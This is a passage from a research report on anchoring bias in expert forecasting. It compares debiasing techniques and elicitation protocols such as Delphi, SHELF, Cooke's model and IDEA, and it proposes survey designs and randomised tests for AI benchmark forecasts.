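Clausen and Welsh (2018), in *Multiple anchors and the MOLE*, compared the MOLE program with ordinary questions. They asked 62 people to compare the number of points teams would score in Australian Rules football matches with an anchor of 20, 90, 160, 230 or 300, and then to forecast the number. Each participant used each method for five matches. The correlation between anchors and forecasts was 0.27 for ordinary questions and 0.02 for MOLE.

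The forecasts got worse, though, missing by an average of 46.3 points with MOLE and 39.9 without it. Clausen and Welsh attribute this to the wide range of values that the program leaves open, and note that the MOLE forecasts tracked the differences between matches somewhat better. The program's arithmetic may also contribute to the error. Suppose a fan expects 90 points and the program offers 200 and 280. She is certain that 200 is closer, so the program records an estimate of 200, which is 110 points more than she expects.

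Random numbers in the estimates also make the anchoring result harder to interpret. They weaken the estimates' correlation with everything else, including the anchor, so a lower correlation could partly reflect added noise. The procedure might suit quantities people know very little about. In the same experiment, people who followed football closely showed much less anchoring on ordinary questions (a correlation of −0.46 between interest and anchoring), so knowledgeable forecasters would have less to gain from the procedure.

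### Training and prompts

Training can improve forecasts without reducing anchoring. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, randomly assigned people in a four-year series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments to receive training or none. The course took less than an hour and covered several principles of reasoning, including how to watch for biases. Trained forecasters had Brier scores 6 to 11% better than the control group's. (A Brier score measures the squared distance between the probabilities people gave and what happened, so lower is better.)

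That is a good result for an hour of training, but nobody showed the forecasters high and low anchors, so we don't know whether the training made them less susceptible to anchoring. Chang and colleagues call for research to isolate which parts of the course helped. One part taught people to base forecasts on how often similar events had happened before. People who learn this may rely more on past figures than they used to, and forecast better because of it.

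The same distinction applies to language models. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* tested 38 prompts on four 2024 models with 100 yes-or-no questions. Telling the models to avoid being influenced by initial values changed the Brier score by 0.001, a negligible amount. Of all 38 prompts, this one produced the forecasts closest to 50%, at an average distance of 11.9 percentage points, compared with 13.4 under the plain prompt. A prompt that told the models to start from the historical frequency of similar events did slightly better than the plain one in a simple comparison, but not in the main analysis. The questions included no anchors, so these results measure the prompts' effect on accuracy, not on anchoring.

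### How do the techniques compare?

| Technique | Main evidence | Change in anchoring | Burden | Fit to an old but relevant number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 408 students | No significant reduction | A few sentences | Poor, since people don't know how far to correct |
| Payment for accuracy | 58 students, plus later work on direction | None with the direction unclear; more adjustment with it clear | Money, and a wait for the outcome | Better for benchmark records than for risk estimates |
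| Reasons against the number | 60 car experts | Gap down by two-thirds | One extra question | Good, but can overcorrect |
| Whole distribution | 732 online participants | Gap down by 58% | A drawing tool and some practice | Promising, but untested for a single future outcome |
| Own estimate first | Studies that measure anchoring | Unknown | One extra answer | Good, since the first answer stays on record |
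| Random pairs (MOLE) | 62 participants | Correlation down from 0.27 to 0.02 | Ten judgements per question | Poor, since the errors grew |
| Training | Four years of tournaments | Not measured | Under an hour | Unknown |
| Prompt to ignore initial values | Four language models | Not measured | One sentence | Unknown |

The distribution experiment is the strongest evidence here because it was large and the researchers published their plan in advance. We can't rank it against the car experiment by the size of the reduction, because the people, tasks and anchors were different. The indices were almost identical in the two experiments, at about 0.5 before and 0.16 after.

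### When a correction goes too far

A technique that reduces a number's influence does so whether or not the number is relevant. In the earlier example of a party's support, an old poll shows 40% and a small new one shows 52%. If the old poll is a year old, it should get a weight of 0.25, which makes the best estimate 49%. A person who gives it a weight of 0.5 will answer 46%. If she then uses a technique that cuts the old figure's influence by two-thirds, as listing reasons did among the car experts, the weight drops to about 0.17 and she answers 50%, which is closer to the best estimate.

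If the old poll was taken only a month ago, it should get a weight of 0.8, and the best estimate is 42.4%. Someone who already weights it correctly but applies the same technique to be safe will answer 48.8%, which is more than six points too high, because she had no bias to correct.

Mussweiler and Strack acknowledge this danger, and their data may contain a case of it. An independent expert valued the Opel at 3,300 Marks if a dealer was buying it and 4,500 if a dealer was selling it. Experts who heard the high figure and gave no reasons against it averaged 3,563, within that range. Those who did give reasons averaged 3,130, below it.

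Warnings can also push people in the wrong direction. Wilson and colleagues told one group of students, falsely, that a large number would lower their estimates. These students estimated 641 doctors on average, which was even further above the control group's average than the estimates from groups given a correct warning. An AI survey that warned everyone against being held back by old scores could likewise worsen forecasts that were already too high, as they were for SWE-bench Verified in 2025.

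Asking people to consider the opposite could make some forecasts worse. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* suggests that the technique may work partly because people settle halfway between two possibilities, or move toward the middle of the scale when they feel less certain. Moving toward the middle would look like a successful correction if the old score was 20% and the true outcome was near 50%, but it would increase the error if the old score was 80% and the true outcome was 94%.

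Tests of a technique therefore have to measure accuracy as well as the gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups' answers. In the Rome experiment the real average price was $279.50, and people who saw no anchor guessed too high, so the low anchor happened to pull guesses towards the real price. Drawing a histogram weakened that pull and moved the low-anchor group's average further from the real price, from $292 to $339. But the typical answer in that group was about $32 closer to the real price, because individual answers were less scattered.

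## How should an elicitation protocol for AI forecasts handle reference numbers?

An elicitation protocol is a fixed set of rules for what experts see, the order in which they answer and how organisers combine their answers. For AI forecasts, a sensible protocol would first collect each expert's private forecast, then show current, dated figures, and then let experts revise. Established protocols from other fields contain most of these steps, but researchers have mostly tested how the steps affect accuracy or overconfidence, so we know less about whether they reduce anchoring.

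### Four established protocols

Delphi, the oldest of the four, dates from the 1950s. As *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes it, experts read briefing materials, then separately write down their estimates and reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers, often over several rounds. Because nobody knows whose estimate is whose, a famous expert's number carries no extra weight. But everyone reads the same briefing before giving a first estimate, so an outdated figure in it could affect the whole panel.

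Three rounds of Delphi typically take three to four months. If AI time horizons doubled every four months, a time horizon that was current in the briefing would be about half the true figure by the final round. Researchers have still used Delphi to study the future of AI, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* mentions a review of 13 such studies from 2014 to 2024.

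*Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) describes the Sheffield elicitation framework (SHELF), in which an experienced facilitator first questions each expert alone. The experts then meet, discuss their differences and try to agree on one probability distribution. If they can't, they consider how a rational, impartial observer would describe the group's views.

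The private interviews guard against the influence of colleagues, but experts can still anchor on background figures. In one SHELF study, clinicians estimated how long patients with a blood cancer would survive after a new treatment. The software displayed the survival curve from a shorter study next to their estimates. The curve was relevant evidence, but it also gave every clinician the same starting point. The meeting can add another anchor, such as the first number anyone defends aloud. Soares and colleagues also warn that seeking consensus can make the final distribution artificially narrow.

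In Cooke's classical model, experts answer the real questions along with "seed" questions whose answers only the organisers know. Experts get more weight in the final average if their stated ranges contain the true answers about as often as they should and are narrow enough to be informative. They don't have to see one another's answers, so the protocol needn't create a group anchor.

In a study of antibiotic resistance, experts forecast future resistance rates and also answered ten seed questions about past rates. An AI survey could similarly ask about benchmark results that researchers have measured but not yet published. An expert who stays too close to old scores would get these questions wrong, and their forecasts would count for less. But the seed questions would have to present reference numbers in the same way as the forecasting questions, or an expert could do well on them and still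 anchor when forecasting. Soares and colleagues point out that the weighting may favour experts who are well informed but biased.

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") combines parts of Delphi and Cooke's model. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, sets out the steps. After an opening meeting, each expert researches the questions and answers them without consulting the others. The organisers circulate everyone's estimates under codenames, and a facilitator leads a discussion, asking for instance what could make the true value very high or very low. Each expert then answers again in private, and the organisers average the second set of answers. Once the questions are ready, the process takes two to six weeks.

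Hemming and colleagues warn that experts may anchor on background information, including irrelevant quantities in it, and recommend withholding it until the discussion after the first round. AI researchers who use IDEA haven't always followed this advice. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, the organisers told experts before their first estimate that the criminals had a 25% chance of success without AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, likewise establish the risk without AI before asking how much AI adds. It would be hard to ask about an increase without giving the figure it starts from.

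All four protocols recommend asking for the lowest and highest plausible values before the best guess. An expert who starts with a best guess of 60% may adjust too little from it and set her limits at 55% and 65%. Starting with the limits makes her consider extreme outcomes first, but it reduces only anchoring on her own best guess. If the form gives an outdated record of 40% and she believes it is current, 40% is the obvious lower limit, because records can't fall. The outdated figure would then influence her answer before she had made any guess.

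IDEA also asks how sure she is that the true value lies between her limits. The organisers then stretch or shrink everyone's limits to represent the same level of confidence, usually 80% or 90%:

adjusted lower limit = best guess − (best guess − lower limit) × (common confidence / stated confidence)

Suppose an expert's best guess is 60%, her lower limit is 45%, and she is 60% sure that her range contains the true value. Adjusting her range to 80% confidence moves the lower limit to 60 − 15 × (80 / 60), or 40%. Her colleagues therefore see a limit she never gave. Hemming and colleagues tell organisers to explain this to her and encourage her to correct the limit in the second round if it doesn't match her beliefs.

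### When the group's answer becomes an anchor

Feedback between rounds can correct a mistake or spread it. Suppose five experts forecast the record score on a benchmark, and their answers are 50%, 55%, 60%, 80% and 85%. The first three rely on an outdated score, while the other two know about a newer one. The organisers announce only the median, 60%, and everyone moves halfway towards it, to 55%, 57.5%, 60%, 70% and 72.5%. The median hasn't changed, but the range has halved from 35 percentage points to 17.5. The panel now seems to agree much more closely, even though the two informed experts have moved away from the better evidence.

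If the organisers circulate reasons as well as numbers, experts who know of a newer score than the one on the form can mention it, and the others can correct their baselines. Feedback should therefore include evidence, particularly any that conflicts with the figures on the form.

An example from Hemming and colleagues shows both the benefit of feedback and the difficulty of interpreting it. A group of experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one guessed 0.50 or less, but the last one's guess was so high that the group's average was 10.16. After feedback and discussion, three experts changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true value of 0.14.

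The expert with the high guess may have found a mistake, learned something from the others or simply moved towards them. We can't tell which from the averages. Using the median would have removed most of the error before anyone saw feedback, since the first-round median can't have been above 0.50.

A group median can also go out of date. The forecasting site Metaculus reduces this problem by giving recent forecasts more weight in its median. A survey could instead show the median of only those forecasts made after the latest major result.

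### What have tests of question order and feedback found?

Most of the tests did not measure anchoring. Hemming and colleagues cite one study in which adding one round of discussion to Delphi made answers more accurate, and another in which experts were less overconfident when they had to state how sure they were of their own range. Neither result shows that experts became less susceptible to a misleading number.

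Asking for a private forecast first could make people reluctant to change their answer, because they like to appear consistent. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2020) reports a study about the risk of a recession in which asking people for their own estimate first had no significant effect on how much they learned from an expert forecast. This is encouraging, but AI experts may be more attached to their first answers if they have already defended similar views in public.

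The answer format may also matter. Some surveys list ranges of values, such as "less than 80" and "80 to 85", and ask for the probability of each. Others list probabilities and ask for the matching values, which keeps suggested values out of the answer boxes. For benchmark scores, the LEAP panel asks forecasters for the values they think have a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of being too high.

Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, compared the two formats among 1,147 people. The correlation between a person's accuracy in the first survey and in the fifth was 0.58 when people supplied values and 0.26 when they supplied probabilities. Asking for values therefore identified good forecasters more consistently, although some people gave values in an impossible order. The study didn't measure anchoring, but in the hotel-price experiment people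 anchored less on an earlier number when they filled in printed ranges, so neither format is clearly better.

Organisers could test whether feedback anchors people, without deceiving anyone. They would show each panelist the median forecast of ten randomly chosen colleagues and describe it accurately. Some panelists would see a higher median than others by chance. If those panelists then revised upwards more, the median must have influenced them. Some influence would be sensible, since ten colleagues know things that one person doesn't. Organisers would therefore also have to check whether the revised forecasts were more accurate.

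### Should organisers show the numbers or hold them back?

Hemming and colleagues withhold background figures so that experts start from their own reasoning and sources. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* provides such figures with every question, partly because panelists have limited time. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey of five or six questions, or about eight minutes per question, which leaves little time to track down a benchmark record.

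Whether a protocol should show forecasters the current record depends on how many of them already know it. Suppose the record is 60%, and an informed forecaster who saw no number would answer 80%. Seeing the record on the form lowers answers to 75%, an anchoring index of 0.25, which makes them 5 points too low. If the organisers withhold it, informed forecasters still answer 80%, but those who believe an old record of 40% answer 60%, which is 20 points too low. The average error is the same under both policies if a quarter of the panel is misinformed, and showing the record is better if more are.

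Organisers can't really withhold a public figure, though. IDEA encourages experts to use any source except one another, and LEAP rewards accurate forecasts, which gives panelists a reason to search. Haaland and colleagues describe a study in which paying people for accuracy affected their answers in much the same way as prompting them to google the statistic. Searching can turn up an outdated figure, such as the FrontierMath score of less than 2% that was still on Epoch AI's own page in June 2026. If the form doesn't give a figure, panelists may rely on different ones, and the organisers won't know which.

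Reference numbers can also be much less useful without background information. Lorenz and Fritz had panels of language models predict an AI agent's score on one of two hacking benchmarks, Cybench or CyberGym, from the scores of other agents. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. With the names shown, it was 0.97 and 0.92.

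Most of the improvement came from naming the agents. The models saw the other agents' scores in every version, so the experiment didn't test whether showing scores helps, and human experts may respond differently. But the result suggests that a score is more informative when forecasters know which system achieved it, so a form should name the record holder. The largest deviation on CyberGym came when the missing agent had outperformed every agent the models could see, which is the same situation forecasters face when they predict a new record.

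Reference numbers can also make people's answers more alike. Haaland and colleagues report that people's estimates of US government debt were less scattered after they saw a past figure or one from another country. They interpret this as less measurement error, which is reasonable if people were unsure what a typical debt figure looks like. But anchoring would also reduce the scatter, so organisers shouldn't treat closer agreement as proof that a reference number helped.

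Asking for a forecast both before and after showing the figures gives organisers some of the benefits of each policy. The figures on the form can't have influenced the first answer, and experts can use current information in the second. Asking twice also makes the survey longer. The number of experts completing the LEAP survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, so organisers have good reason to keep forms short. They could ask twice only on questions where an outdated number would do the most damage.

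### A benchmark question from draft to publication

Suppose organisers had drafted a question in January 2026 about the highest score any AI model would reach on FrontierMath by the end of that year. The table lists steps they could have taken. Some come from existing practice, while those marked as proposals appear to be untested in AI surveys.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Use the same test method for the baseline and the outcome | Proposal |
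| Date and source every figure | Proposal |
| Show a series of past records | Existing practice in some surveys; effect on anchoring untested |
| Ask for limits before a best guess | Standard practice; effect on anchoring untested |
| Collect a private forecast before showing figures | IDEA practice; effect on anchoring untested |
| Ask what people think the current record is | Common in economics experiments; proposal for AI surveys |
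| Set a rule for new results and log each version | Proposal |
| Show earlier answers only after a new forecast | Proposal |

The draft question has to specify whose test will decide the outcome. On FrontierMath, for example, OpenAI reported a higher score for o3 than Epoch AI found in its own tests. If Epoch AI's tests will decide the outcome, the baseline should come from them too. The organisers can put a company's higher score in a separate note that explains how the tests differed.

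A question about time horizons should specify the version of the test, because the tasks can change. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's January 2026 update raised the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The question should also specify the success rate, because the 80% horizon is always much shorter than the 50% one, and what happens if METR changes the tasks again before the year ends.

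Each figure needs two dates, the date of the result and the date the organisers last checked for a newer one. Even a recently checked METR figure may not describe the best model in use, because METR does not evaluate every model.

The form would also show how the FrontierMath record had changed:

| Date | Record |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | 2% |
| April 2025 | 19% |
| October 2025 | 29% |
| December 2025 | 40.7% |

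A series of past scores gives forecasters evidence about the rate of progress and may stop them treating one score as the natural starting point. But the apparent trend depends on the starting date. If the odds of solving a problem kept growing at their April to December 2025 rate, the record would be about 77% at the end of 2026. At the average rate since November 2024, it would be about 95%. Organisers could avoid choosing a trend by starting the series with the first comparable result and leaving out any trend line.

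A panelist would first see the question and its rules without any scores. She would give her lowest and highest plausible values, her best guess and her confidence in the range. She would say what she thinks the current record is only after that, so that this answer can't anchor her forecast.

Suppose a forecaster answers 50% and thinks the current record is 25%, so she expects the odds to triple. The form then shows her the actual record of 40.7%. If she still expects the odds to triple, she will revise her forecast to about 67%, which suggests that her mistake was about the current record. If she moves only to 55%, she may be anchoring on her first answer, or she may think the remaining problems are much harder. A sentence of explanation from her would help the organisers tell the difference.

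Before launch, the organisers should decide what to do if someone publishes a new record during the survey, as METR did in the last days of the LEAP survey in May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute mentioned the new record when summarising the forecasts, but gave a single median for each group, so readers of the summary can't compare forecasts made before and after the news.

The organisers could add any qualifying result to the form within a day, tell everyone who had already answered, and let them revise their forecasts. They would also keep the original answers. Leaving the form unchanged would be simpler, but panelists who followed the news would start from a different baseline from everyone else. Whichever rule the organisers choose, the survey software should record which figures each person saw and when they answered. Otherwise nobody can check later whether the figures affected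 the forecasts.

Older forecasts also become reference numbers when a survey repeats its questions. The LEAP organisers plan to repeat questions from the second year onwards and to let panelists compare their forecasts with other people's. Comparing forecasts could help panelists learn, but organisers should collect a new private forecast from each panelist before showing them their old answer or the group's. Panelists could then see their old answer and say whether they had changed their mind or forgotten it. Some may remember the old median from published reports, so the form should ask whether they do.

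The published results should include the first and final medians, anonymous individual forecasts, the figures on the form and participants' beliefs about the current record. They should also show the record on the day of the survey next to the headline forecast, so that anyone who quotes the forecast a year later can more easily tell how much has changed.

### A randomised test of the baseline

Organisers could measure anchoring on an old score using only true figures. They could use the design described earlier, in which everyone sees the current record and a random half also see the old score.

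The old score would also be evidence of growth, which could raise forecasts and hide the anchoring effect. To prevent this, the organisers could give all the forecasters the same information by showing them the full series on an earlier page, then repeat the old score beside the answer box for only half of them. However, the series could anchor both groups, so this version would probably underestimate the total effect.

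With two equal groups, 80% power and a 5% significance level, the required sample is approximately:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

Here d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. Power of 80% means the test would detect a true difference of that size four times out of five. Detecting a d of 0.3 with that power takes about 175 people per group, or 350 in total, slightly more than the 339 experts who completed at least one of LEAP's first three surveys.

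Haaland and colleagues recommend at least 700 people per group, because the effects of information in the experiments they review are usually around 0.15 standard deviations. A single survey of experts usually has fewer respondents. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), for example, summarises responses from 277 experts and 58 superforecasters. Splitting the experts in half would allow a test to detect a difference as small as 0.34 standard deviations, or 0.31 if the superforecasters were included.

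Randomising each question separately for each expert would give more information from the same panel. One expert might see the old score on two questions and only the current score on the other three. If 277 experts each answered five questions, there would be 1,385 forecasts, or about 690 in each condition. That would be enough to detect an average effect of about 0.15, but not to show reliably how the effect differed between questions.

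The old and new figures also have to be far enough apart. METR's records of 1.5 and 3.1 hours differ by about a factor of two. If one standard deviation in people's forecasts also corresponds to a factor of two, a difference of 0.3 standard deviations means a pass-through of about 0.29. If the old record had been 2.8 hours, even a pass-through of 1 would shift forecasts by only 0.15 standard deviations, which a test with 175 people per group would probably miss.

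A test of that size would have a margin of error of about 0.21 standard deviations either way. If it found no difference, the organisers could rule out an anchoring effect as large as the 0.58 found in the legal experiments, but not a small one.

Haaland and colleagues also suggest asking people again a few weeks later, since they consider anchoring short-lived. But the effect of real information fades too. In the recession study, people initially moved about 32% of the way from their own estimate to the expert forecast, but two weeks later they were only 13% of the way there. So if the old score's effect faded after two weeks, that wouldn't prove it was anchoring.

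The organisers should tell participants about the test after the survey closes. Telling each person as soon as they finish would be more open, but early respondents might then mention the test to colleagues who hadn't answered yet. The organisers can use the consent form to disclose in advance that some panelists will see different background figures. Afterwards, they should tell each person which version they saw and why, and repeat the current record.

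LEAP rewards accurate forecasts, so a panelist could lose money because the organisers chose to show her an old score. They could avoid this by comparing her accuracy only with other panelists who saw the same version, or by letting everyone revise their forecasts before scoring. Panelists who learn about the test may also start checking every baseline. Their forecasts might improve, but a second test on the same panel would be harder to interpret, so the organisers should run the most important comparison first.
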